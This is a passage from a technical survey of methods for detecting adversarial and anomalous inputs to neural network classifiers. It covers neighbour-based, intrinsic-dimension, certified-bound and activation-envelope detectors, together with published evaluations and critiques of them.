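The main contribution of Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, is a detector called JTLA, which turns neighbour counts into a statistical test. In each layer, it counts how many of the input's k nearest neighbours belong to each class. It then compares these counts kᵢ with the proportions πᵢ that are typical of clean inputs with the same predicted class:

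T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)).

Suppose the neighbours of inputs classified as cats are normally 80% cats and 20% dogs in some layer. With ten neighbours, eight cats and two dogs give T = 0. Two cats and eight dogs give T = 2 log(0.25) + 8 log(4), or about 8.3.

The typical size of T differs between layers, so JTLA converts each T to a p-value, the share of clean inputs with a T at least as large. One version also computes p-values for pairs of layers. A pair can be informative even if neither T is very unusual on its own. For example, 10% of clean inputs might reach the input's T in one layer and 10% in the other, but only 1% in both. JTLA combines all these p-values by adding their logarithms.

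It then repeats the calculation for every class that might be the true one. The final score is

log(p_other / p_predicted),

where p_predicted is the combined p-value for the predicted class and p_other is the highest one among the remaining classes. If an input is very unusual for a cat (0.001) but quite normal for a dog (0.5), its score is log 500, or about 6.2. An input that is unusual for every class gets a lower score, so this version looks specifically for images that have moved from one class to another.

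Adding the logarithms of the p-values gives a true probability only if the p-values are independent, and those from neighbouring layers are not. But JTLA sets its threshold from the scores of clean inputs, so the false positive rate should still be close to the intended one. Fitting the detector requires no adversarial examples.

Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST against five other methods, including those of Lee and colleagues and of Papernot and McDaniel. They used average precision, which, unlike the AUC, depends on how rare adversarial examples are. JTLA did best in almost all cases. The Mahalanobis and pooled-neighbour methods did well in some tests and failed in others, and LID did poorly in nearly all of them.

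This result is notable because the Mahalanobis and LID detectors had trained on adversarial examples and JTLA had not. It also differs from the high scores that Lee and colleagues reported. The two papers used different attack settings and measures, and in both, the inventors' own method scored best. On out-of-distribution images, Raghuram and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector did better than their own, although it had the advantage of training on other out-of-distribution images.

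### Changes from one layer to the next

In *NIC* (2019), Ma, Liu and colleagues model the activations within each layer and the relation between consecutive layers. They argue that some attacks produce unusual activation values, while others activate an unusual set of neurons in the next layer.

NIC fits a one-class support vector machine to the activation values of each layer. The machine is trained only on clean activations and learns a boundary around them that can have almost any shape. The relation between two layers is harder to model because a single layer can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. NIC therefore attaches a small softmax classifier to each layer and trains it to predict the image's class from that layer alone.

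Each pair of consecutive layers then gives two short lists of class probabilities, and another one-class model learns which combinations occur for clean images. A change from cat to dog between two layers may be common and a change from truck to dog may be very rare, but Katzir and Elovici's likelihood treats both alike because it records only that the label changed. A final one-class model combines the results from all layers and pairs.

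On MNIST, NIC detected every adversarial example from the gradient-based attacks, with false positive rates between 2.5% and 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, it detected over 90% of those from each attack, with false positive rates of about 4%. Each detection rate comes from only 100 adversarial images. Models of activation values worked better against most L∞ attacks, which change many pixels slightly, and models of layer pairs worked better against most L0 attacks, which change a few pixels a lot. Results were mixed against L2 attacks. NIC therefore needs both kinds of model.

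Ma, Liu and colleagues also tested LID. It caught 93% of gradient-based attacks on MNIST, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet, but its false positive rates were relatively high. MagNet, which applies autoencoders to pixels instead of activations, worked well against L∞ attacks but poorly against L0 and most L2 attacks.

On ImageNet, NIC still detected over 90% of adversarial examples in most tests, but its false positive rate was between 7.2% and 14.6%, depending on the network.

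## Local intrinsic dimension

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) uses only the distances from an input to its neighbours, whereas JTLA and similar methods use the neighbours' classes. Ma and colleagues proposed LID to characterise adversarial examples, and later papers often use it as a baseline for their own detectors.

### Estimating a dimension from distances

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions volume grows as r^m, so the volumes V₁ and V₂ of two balls with radii r₁ and r₂ reveal m:

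m = log(V₂/V₁) / log(r₂/r₁).

Counting data points can replace measuring volume. If 10 data points lie within distance 1 of x and 80 lie within distance 2, then m = log 8 / log 2 = 3, even if each point has 3,072 coordinates.

For the formal definition, let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance r of x. The local intrinsic dimension of x is the value that

r·F′(r) / F(r)

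approaches as r shrinks to zero. This ratio compares the relative growth of F with the relative growth of r. If F(r) = c·r^m, then F′(r) = c·m·r^(m−1), and the ratio is exactly m. On real data the result need not be a whole number.

A defender has only a finite sample and can't let r shrink to zero. Ma and colleagues therefore estimate LID from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours:

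LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹.

The formula works because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. The outer shell, one tenth of the radius thick, contains 27% of the volume in three dimensions and 79% in fifteen. So if nearly all of a point's k nearest neighbours are about as far away as the k-th, the local dimension is probably high. For example, if the four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the estimated LID is about 3.5. If they are at 0.85, 0.92, 0.97 and 1.0, it is about 14.5.

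Doubling every distance leaves the estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) unchanged but would sharply lower a kernel density score, so the two scores can disagree. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours (0.19), but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

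### Why adversarial examples might have a higher LID

Ma and colleagues assume that adversarial images lie just off the surface that contains the clean data. A clean image's LID should then be close to the dimension of that surface. An adversarial image lies in a region that extends in many more directions, so they expect its LID to be much higher.

The estimate uses distances to clean images, which don't come from the adversarial region, so it can't measure that region's dimension. The formal definition also fails for an input that lies off the surface. There is no clean data within a small enough distance of the input, so F(r) is zero and the ratio becomes 0/0.

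Ma and colleagues also expect the LID estimate to be higher for an adversarial image because its neighbours should come from several classes, and so from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. They reason that if nearly all the neighbours came from the image's original surface, the image would probably not be adversarial. But nearly all of them could also come from the wrong class, and then the LID might look normal.

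The LID estimate can be high even when the data has few dimensions. Suppose that the clean data lies on a line, with points at 0.85, 0.92, 0.97 and 1.0, and that the input is at 0. The data is one-dimensional, but the estimate is 14.5 because the points are much closer to each other than to the input. Here LID measures how isolated the input is, which may still help detect attacks.

### The detector and its results

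To train a detector, Ma and colleagues take a minibatch of 100 clean images and make two altered versions of each, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. They run all 300 images through the network. In each layer, they estimate every image's LID from its k nearest neighbours among the 100 clean images, with k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN. They then train a logistic regression classifier on each image's LID estimates, one per layer, to separate the adversarial images from the clean and noisy ones.

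Small minibatches greatly reduce computation, but they make the estimate less local and less precise. Twenty neighbours are a fifth of a minibatch of 100. With ten classes, each class has only about ten images in the minibatch, so even a clean image usually has neighbours from at least two classes. An estimate from 20 distances also varies by a little over a fifth through chance alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are unstable but think training on several layers compensates for this. Minibatches of 1,000 improved detection further.

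The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10. The first two detectors were trained on the attack used to test them, and the third was trained only on the fast gradient method.

| Detector | Fast gradient | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 70.4% | 81.3% | 98.9% | 88.9% | 93.8% |
| LID | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| LID, trained on fast gradient | 82.4% | 82.3% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 93.3% |

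LID did better than a combination of density and dropout against every attack. Like density, it detected the simple fast gradient method less well than Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. This weakness was specific to CIFAR-10, since its AUC against the fast gradient method was about 97% on both MNIST and SVHN.

LID's 98.9% against Carlini and Wagner's attack also depends on the network. On the residual network that Lee and colleagues used, LID reached only 82.2%.

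Training on the fast gradient method alone lowered the detector's score by six to eight points against three of the other attacks and barely lowered it against BIM-A. Ma and colleagues concluded that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties, but they had tested transfer from only one attack, and later experiments on ImageNet contradict their conclusion.

LID distinguished adversarial images mainly in the last layers of the network. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, LID in the convolutional layers did not separate adversarial images from the others. It began to do so in the fully connected layers that follow, and did so most strongly in the final softmax layer.

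One possible explanation is that images of the same class form tight clusters only in the last layers. There, a clean image might have nine neighbours from its own class at a distance of 0.1 and eleven from other classes at 1.0, which gives an LID of about 1. An adversarial image between two clusters might have ten neighbours at 0.8 and ten at 1.0, for an LID of about 9. If so, LID detects inputs that don't fit well into any cluster. An adversarial image in the middle of the wrong cluster would have a low LID, like a clean image.

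The experiments may also have made detection easier than it would be in practice. Ma and colleagues looked for each adversarial test image's neighbours in a clean minibatch that included its original, which a real detector would not have. The noisy images also had their originals in the minibatch, which limits the problem, but the clean images had no such counterpart.

### The failed attack

Ma and colleagues also tried to attack their own detector. They modified Carlini and Wagner's attack to minimise

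‖x′ − x‖² + α·(ℓ(x′) + ℓ_LID(x′)).

The term ℓ is small when the network gives the wrong class, and ℓ_LID is small when the LID in the layer just before the softmax is low. For each image, they searched for the best α between 0.001 and 1,000,000.

On 1,000 images per dataset, the attack failed 100% of the time on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN against a detector that used only the layer under attack. It always failed against the full detector, but this is weak evidence because the attack was not designed to lower the LID in the other layers. Ma and colleagues concluded that including LID in the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

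Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same failure, arguing that a failure rate near 100% means the attack's search got stuck. The attack may change the image by any amount, so in principle it could turn a photograph of a dog into an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the network would classify as a cat and the detector would accept. A successful change therefore exists for practically every image.

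They traced the problem to changes in the image's nearest neighbours. At each step, the gradient gives a direction that lowers the LID with respect to the current k neighbours. But as the image moves, its neighbours change, and that direction may not lower the LID with respect to the new ones. The attack produced images that either did not fool the classifier or did not fool the detector. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on some kind of unhelpful gradient.

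### High-confidence examples

Athalye and colleagues attacked the classifier alone, as an oblivious attacker would, and made high-confidence adversarial examples with the smallest L∞ change they could find. With a budget of 0.015, about half the usual 8/255, this reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. They tested one LID detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and another that they had trained themselves on the fast gradient method. LID flagged 3% of the adversarial examples and 2% of unmodified test images, which is hardly better than flagging inputs at random.

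These examples differed in two ways from those that Ma and colleagues had detected so well, which were made with the low-confidence version of the attack (κ = 0) and minimised L2 distance. Since both settings changed at once, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Athalye and colleagues also report that Ma and colleagues intended LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. They ask whether a high LID is a basic property of such examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

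Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied only the attack confidence, κ. They used Ma and colleagues' networks and detector settings and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They trained a new detector for each confidence level, so the training and test examples always had the same confidence. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.1% at κ = 0 and 93.9% at κ = 10, but only about 83% from κ = 20 upward. The share of attacks detected fell from 89% to about 40%.

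This fits the cluster picture, where an attack that goes further into the wrong class ends up among that class's images. But high confidence doesn't always make an attack hard to detect. Like kernel density, LID detected BIM-B examples almost perfectly, perhaps because these examples overshoot the clean images of the wrong class.

Confidence probably wasn't the only cause of the near-total failure that Athalye and colleagues found. Lu, Chen and Yu's detectors still had an AUC of 83%, far better than guessing, but they had been trained on matching examples, unlike the detectors that Athalye and colleagues tested.

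One remedy is to train on several confidence levels together. When Lu, Chen and Yu trained a detector on five levels, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was between 82% and 84% at all of them, including κ = 0, where the specialised detector had reached 99.1%. This could be because LID changes differently at different confidence levels, while logistic regression adds up the layers' estimates with the same weights at every level.

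They also tested the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that penalises the sum of the absolute changes as well as L2 distance. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, one version of it lowered the AUC to 82.2%, even though the detector had trained on the same attack. So changing the attack's distance measure can reduce LID's performance without raising its confidence setting.

Finally, they made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another. On MNIST, high-confidence elastic-net examples reduced the second network's accuracy to 1.8%, and its LID detector caught 31% of them. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 23%, but this figure means less because the network still classified 69% of the transferred images correctly.

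### Intrinsic dimension and vulnerability

A separate line of theory connects LID with how easily an attacker can change an input's neighbours. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in a nearest-neighbour search, the average change needed to turn a query's k-th nearest neighbour into its nearest one shrinks as LID grows.

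The growth rule for volume explains why. If the LID at the query is m, the number of items within a distance r grows as r^m. To rise from rank k to rank 1, an item must shrink its distance to the query by a factor of about k^(1/m). It therefore has to cover a share of roughly

1 − k^(−1/m)

of that distance. For the 100th neighbour, this is 60% of the way if m = 5 but only 14% if m = 30. Furon measured LID values that often exceed 30 in the features that a residual network computes from CIFAR and ImageNet images (*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, 2020).

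A longer study, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), extends the theory to four cases. The attacker moves the query either towards or away from a target item, and the relevant rank is either the target's among the query's neighbours or the query's among the target's neighbours.

Furon showed that one of the theorems in that study is too strong. Under the theorem, any change slightly larger than the formula's value is certain to succeed, but the distances vary at random, so such a change succeeds only with a certain probability. For the 100th neighbour and m = 30, Furon's distribution gives a 37% chance of success for a change of 14% of the distance and about 90% for a change of 20%. The study's main conclusion still holds, since the necessary change shrinks as m grows. Furon's distribution also closely matched measurements on six large datasets.

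Ma and colleagues regard this theory as complementary to their own work, but it doesn't support their detector directly. It concerns searches by distance and assumes that each item can be moved directly in feature space, whereas an attacker on a deep classifier has to produce that movement by changing pixels. It also predicts that clean inputs with a high LID are easier to attack, not that an attack raises LID. If both claims hold, a detector that flags high LID would tend to raise false alarms on the most vulnerable clean inputs.

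### Keeping the neighbour terms separate

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, argue that LID loses information by averaging over near and distant neighbours. Their detector, multiLID, keeps each term −log(rᵢ/r_k) as a separate number. For example, neighbour distances of (0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.315, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0) both give an LID of 3.5, but their multiLID vectors are (0.69, 0.36, 0.11, 0) and (1.16, 0, 0, 0). With 13 layers and 20 neighbours, the detector receives 260 numbers per image instead of 13.

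A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the image. Its AUC was 100% against each of six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Plain LID did much worse against attacks that make very small changes. On ImageNet, its AUC was 60.3% against DeepFool and 62.0% against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The choice of layers also mattered. When Lorenz and colleagues replaced convolutional outputs with the last ReLU outputs of each block, plain LID's AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.2% to 98.8%. Some of the disagreement between earlier tests of LID may therefore come from their use of different layers. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, the last layers were the most informative.

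MultiLID's perfect scores on every dataset call for some caution. The method can recognise an input that has one unusually close neighbour. If Lorenz and colleagues compared each adversarial image with a minibatch containing its original, as Ma and colleagues did, the closeness of the original might explain part of the result. Lorenz and colleagues say they have not solved detection, because they trained and tested each detector on one attack with fixed settings.

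Their own transfer tests support this caution. On ImageNet, a random forest trained on fast gradient method attacks had an average AUC of only 55.8% on the other five attacks. Transfer worked much better between similar attacks. For example, the AUC was 100% in both directions between DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

A high AUC did not guarantee a usable detector. On a CIFAR-10 network, multiLID trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack had an AUC of 99.9% against the basic iterative method but an accuracy of only 52.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector ranked nearly all adversarial images above the clean ones, but the threshold it had learned from the first attack separated them poorly for the second. A defender who doesn't know the new attack has no examples of it to use in correcting the threshold.

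In the most striking transfer result, a detector using plain LID with logistic regression on ImageNet was trained on DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack and had an AUC of about 1% against the basic iterative method. It almost always rated an attacked image as less suspicious than a clean one. The changes in LID that identify attacks seeking the smallest change to an image were thus nearly the reverse of those that identify the basic iterative method. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all adversarial examples share similar dimensional properties.

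*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) applies the multiLID features beyond attacks, using them to recognise images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. It uses ten neighbours in each of eight layers, which gives 80 features per image.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*GeoDetect* later applied LID to models that connect images with text, and also tested neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. The last three scores use only the image encoder's output and a threshold. LID uses several layers and a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples. For models that fuse image and text, LID also uses the part of the network that combines them, which improves detection of attacks that alter both. *GeoDetect* reports high AUCs across several models, including under attacks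 adapted to the detector.

*GradID* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of the network's gradients instead of its activations. For language models, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's tokens at each layer to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) combines LID with a measure of curvature.

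The most detailed recent test is on speech. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) studies WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two networks that learn from unlabelled recordings. Each network cuts a recording into short frames and computes a list of activations for every frame. The paper estimates the LID of each frame in each of 12 layers, then averages each layer's estimates over the recording, which gives 12 numbers for a classifier.

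Unlike Ma and colleagues, who measure distances to clean data, they take the neighbours of a frame in an attacked recording from other attacked frames, so the estimate describes the region where the attacked data lies. For detection, they compute it from the frames of a single recording, so the detector needs no clean reference set when it runs.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compared adversarial changes with three harmless disturbances: random noise, crowd babble and a second speaker. They varied each disturbance from as loud as the speech down to a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The AUC for telling adversarial recordings from harmlessly disturbed ones ranged from 78% to 100%.

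Loud disturbances of every kind raised LID in these speech models, so a high LID can come from a noisy room as well as from an attacker. Higher LID also came with more errors in the transcript. LID separates harmless from adversarial disturbances most clearly when they are faint, because as the disturbances became quieter, LID returned to normal for the harmless ones but stayed high in the early layers for the adversarial ones. In Ma and colleagues' image networks, the adversarial signal had appeared in the last layers.

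## Convex outer approximations and detection with a guarantee

Density, Mahalanobis, neighbour and LID scores compare an input with examples the defender has collected, and none of them is proven to catch a given attack. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) proposes a detection rule that provably flags every adversarial example within a chosen L∞ budget ε, however the attacker found it. The rule also flags some clean inputs, and nearly all of them on an ordinarily trained network.

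### The adversarial polytope

Suppose a network assigns an input x to class y. Each change that the attacker may make produces a list of logits, and the set of all these lists is the adversarial polytope,

Z(x) = {z(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε},

where z(x′) is the list of logits for x′. The attacker can change the prediction only if Z(x) contains a point at which some other class k has a logit at least as large as that of y. The defender therefore looks for the smallest value of the margin z_y − z_k over the set. If this value is positive for every k, no change within the budget alters the prediction, and the calculation is a certificate for x.

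The exact minimum is hard to find because every ReLU that can switch on or off within the budget bends the network's function. With N such neurons, Z(x) can consist of up to 2^N flat pieces, and it is usually not convex. Projected gradient descent and similar attacks search this set by following the gradient and can get stuck before they reach the minimum, so a failed attack does not prove that no attack would succeed.

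Wong and Kolter enclose Z(x) in a convex outer approximation, a larger set with flat sides and no dents. If the margin is positive everywhere in the larger set, it is also positive everywhere in Z(x). A negative margin in the larger set is inconclusive because it may occur only at points outside Z(x).

### Three constraints for each ReLU

Let s be the weighted sum that enters a neuron and h = max(0, s) its output. Suppose we know that s stays between l and u for every input within the budget. We need no approximation if l is at least zero, because the neuron then outputs s, or if u is at most zero, because it then outputs 0.

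If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron may be on or off. Wong and Kolter then replace the equation h = max(0, s) with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against s, these describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along its two lower sides. With l = −0.5 and u = 0.9, the ReLU outputs 0 for a sum of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.32.

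All the conditions are now linear. Each input value lies within ε of its original value, each layer computes weighted sums, and each uncertain neuron satisfies three inequalities. The margin is also linear in the logits, so finding its smallest value is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. A ten-class network needs nine such programs per input, one for each class that could replace the predicted one.

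### A safe bound from one backward pass

A linear program for an image network can have many thousands of variables, so solving one for every image would be slow. Wong and Kolter avoid this by using the program's dual, a maximisation problem whose feasible solutions all have values at or below the original minimum. Any feasible dual solution therefore gives a valid lower bound on the margin, even if it is far from optimal.

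One backward pass through the network finds such a solution. It starts with the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. If an uncertain neuron has a positive weight, a small activation lowers the margin, so the pass replaces h with the lower bound αs, where α is any number from 0 to 1. If the weight is negative, a large activation lowers the margin, so the pass replaces h with the upper side of the triangle.

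Each s is a weighted sum of the activations one layer earlier, so the pass can collect terms and repeat the step. At the input it arrives at an inequality of the form

margin ≥ a₁x′₁ + … + aₙx′ₙ + b.

Changing each x′ᵢ by up to ε lowers the right-hand side by at most ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). Subtracting this amount from the right-hand side's value at x gives the bound. The calculation multiplies by the weight matrices in reverse order, as backpropagation does in training, so it runs on the same software and hardware. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper side of the triangle.

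The pass requires the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, which Wong and Kolter compute one layer at a time. The toy layer with weights (3, −4) and (−2, 5) illustrates the first step. For the input (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, the first neuron's sum is 0.2 and can move by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.9. The second neuron's sum is 0.8 and can also move by 0.7, so it lies between 0.1 and 1.5. The second neuron is therefore always on, so only the first needs a triangle.

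A backward pass from a second-layer neuron through the first layer gives a lower bound on the neuron's weighted sum, and another pass gives an upper bound. The third layer then uses the bounds of the first two, and so on up to the logits. The number of passes grows with the number of hidden neurons, although a graphics processor can run many passes at once. Loose bounds in early layers also widen the triangles in later layers, so the error tends to build up with depth.

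### Why the rule misses no attack within the budget

Let x′ be the input that the system receives. For each class other than the predicted class C(x′), the rule computes a lower bound on the margin between C(x′) and that class over all inputs within ε of x′. It accepts x′ only if every bound is positive.

Suppose that x′ is an adversarial example made from a correctly classified image x. Then ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and C(x) ≠ C(x′). Distance is symmetric, so x lies within ε of x′. At x, the network's score for C(x) is at least as high as its score for C(x′), so the smallest margin between C(x′) and C(x) within ε of x′ is zero or negative. A lower bound on that margin can't exceed it, so the bound is also zero or negative and the rule flags x′.

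The defender doesn't need to know x, and the proof holds however the attacker chose x′. Knowing the detector and all its parameters therefore doesn't help an attacker who stays within ε of x. High-confidence adversarial examples defeated LID in several experiments, but they don't help this attacker either, because they are still within ε of x.

The guarantee does not cover changes larger than the budget ε. If ε is 0.1, the network may give an image with changes of 0.2 the same wrong class as every input within 0.1 of it. The rule will then accept the image if the bounds are tight enough to confirm that these inputs all get the same class. Even a slight rotation can change many pixels by more than ε. The guarantee also does not cover ordinary mistakes on unaltered images. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can push clean images towards a decision boundary until the rule rejects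 them.

### A false alarm from two identical neurons

A very small network shows how the relaxation causes false alarms. It has a single input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and two identical neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x). The margin of the predicted class over its only rival is

0.3 + h₁ − h₂.

The two neurons always cancel, so the margin is 0.3 for every x and no attack can succeed. But the relaxation gives each neuron its own triangle, with l = −1 and u = 1, so at x = 0 each activation can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 independently of the other. The linear program therefore gives a margin of −0.2, at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5. No real input produces that pair of activations, so the rule flags a harmless input.

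The backward pass gives the same answer here. It replaces h₁ with αx and h₂ with (x + 1)/2, so the margin is at least

−0.2 + (α − 0.5)x.

Wong and Kolter's choice of α is 0.5 here, which gives a bound of −0.2. Setting α to 0 or 1 would give −0.7, which is equally valid but looser. No value of α gives a positive bound, because the linear program does not account for how the neurons' values change together.

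### How many clean inputs the rule flags

Wong and Kolter reduce false alarms by training the network to have good bounds. For each training image, they compute the worst-case margins over the enlarged set and minimise the error these margins would produce. The backward pass is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training works.

A network's robust error bound is the share of test images for which the method can't prove that every input within the budget gets the correct class. This bound also limits the detector's false alarm rate on clean test images. If the method has such a proof for a clean image, then the image itself gets the correct class and all its margins are positive, so the rule accepts it. The rule can therefore flag only clean images that lack a proof. With robust training, the reported bound on MNIST is 5.82%, so the rule flags at most 5.82% of clean test digits.

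The same figures also give a minimum alarm rate, because the rule must flag every image that the network classifies correctly but the method can't certify. On MNIST, the network misclassifies 1.80% of the digits without any attack, so at least 5.82% − 1.80% = 4.02% of the digits raise an alarm. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to three datasets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the budgets are on the 0–1 pixel scale.

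| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean error | Error under projected gradient descent | Robust error bound | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% | At least 98.9% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 4.0% to 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% | At least 90.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% | 12.8% to 34.5% |
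| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% | At least 84.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% | 20.3% to 40.7% |

Ordinary networks do so badly mainly because most inputs have real errors nearby, not because the relaxation is loose. On MNIST, projected gradient descent found errors within the budget for 81.68% of the digits. Even a perfect verifier would have to flag the roughly 80.6% of digits that the network classifies correctly but that have such an error nearby. A better bound could therefore leave at most a fifth of the clean digits unflagged, whereas robust training leaves about 95% unflagged.

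Robust training reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it more than doubles the clean error, from 9.36% to 21.73%. On SVHN, clean error rises from 16.01% to 20.38% even though the perturbation limit is only a tenth as large, about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. Unlike most detectors that use activations, this one requires the defender to replace the classifier and accept more mistakes on clean images.

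### Closeness to a boundary instead of rarity

The rule flags inputs that are close to a decision boundary, or that the bounds can't prove are far from one. It doesn't depend on how rare those inputs are, and it uses no data manifold, density estimate or set of clean reference images.

Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries show the difference. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of 0.1·x₁ + x₂, the clean data are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and ε = 0.15. An attacker can change the score by up to 0.15 × 1.1 = 0.165. Both clean points have scores of magnitude 0.1, so the rule flags them. The point (1, −5) is far from the clean data, but its score is −4.9, so the rule accepts it. A density score would accept both clean points and flag (1, −5).

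If the classifier used the sign of x₁ instead, the rule would accept both clean points. The rule's false alarm rate therefore depends on where the network's decision boundaries lie, which is why robust training matters so much. The certificate shows only that the network gives the same class to all similar inputs, even if that class makes no sense, so a user who also wants to catch photographs of unknown objects or plain static needs another detector.

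### Envelopes around the activations seen in training

Another group of methods from formal verification does measure whether an input is unusual. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) draws boxes around a layer's training activations and flags any input whose activations fall outside them. A box records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, so it assumes nothing about how the values are distributed between them.

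Henzinger and colleagues run the correctly classified training images of each class through the network and record their activations. They divide these into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a new input only if its activations lie in one of the predicted class's boxes. In their worked example with two neurons, one class has the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] and the other has [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. An input with activations (0.2, 0.42) would lie outside both, so the monitor would reject it whichever class the network predicted.

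The boxes contain all the training activations used to build them, so the monitor never rejects those images. This guarantee is about false alarms, whereas Wong and Kolter's is about missed attacks. The boxes also contain large regions with no training activations. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that a single box can be coarse enough to include an out-of-distribution input, which is the reason for using several clusters.

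An attacker can also try to place an image's activations inside a box. Sabour and colleagues altered images so that their activations closely matched those of a natural image from another class. If the natural image is in the training set and the match is close enough, the altered image passes the monitor. Boxes in several layers would make this harder, but *Outside the Box* does not prove it impossible.

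Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, then tested detection on images from the remaining classes rather than on adversarial examples. Enlarging the MNIST boxes by 9% removed all false alarms in a test with five known and five unknown classes. Checking a box takes only two comparisons per neuron, and monitoring all 10,000 MNIST test images took about two seconds. More precise shapes called octagons, which also limit pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds in one layer and did worse than boxes in four layers.

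*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an earlier monitor that stores which neurons are on and which are off, much like the codes in SafetyNet. Each class has a "comfort zone" that contains the patterns seen in training and any patterns that differ from them in only a few neurons. Henzinger and colleagues tried to build this monitor for a layer of 84 neurons but ran out of memory.

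In practice, such monitors can raise too many alarms because small changes in lighting move the activations just outside the recorded range. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, therefore widens the envelope with the same kind of worst-case bounds that verifiers use. For each training image, Cheng records the range that each neuron could reach if every input value changed by up to Δ, rather than a single activation per neuron. For the toy layer and the input (0.6, 0.4), the ordinary monitor would store the point (0.2, 0.8), while the widened one with Δ = 0.1 would store the box [0, 0.9] × [0.1, 1.5].

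Cheng proves that the widened monitor never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training image. In a laboratory test on a small race track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

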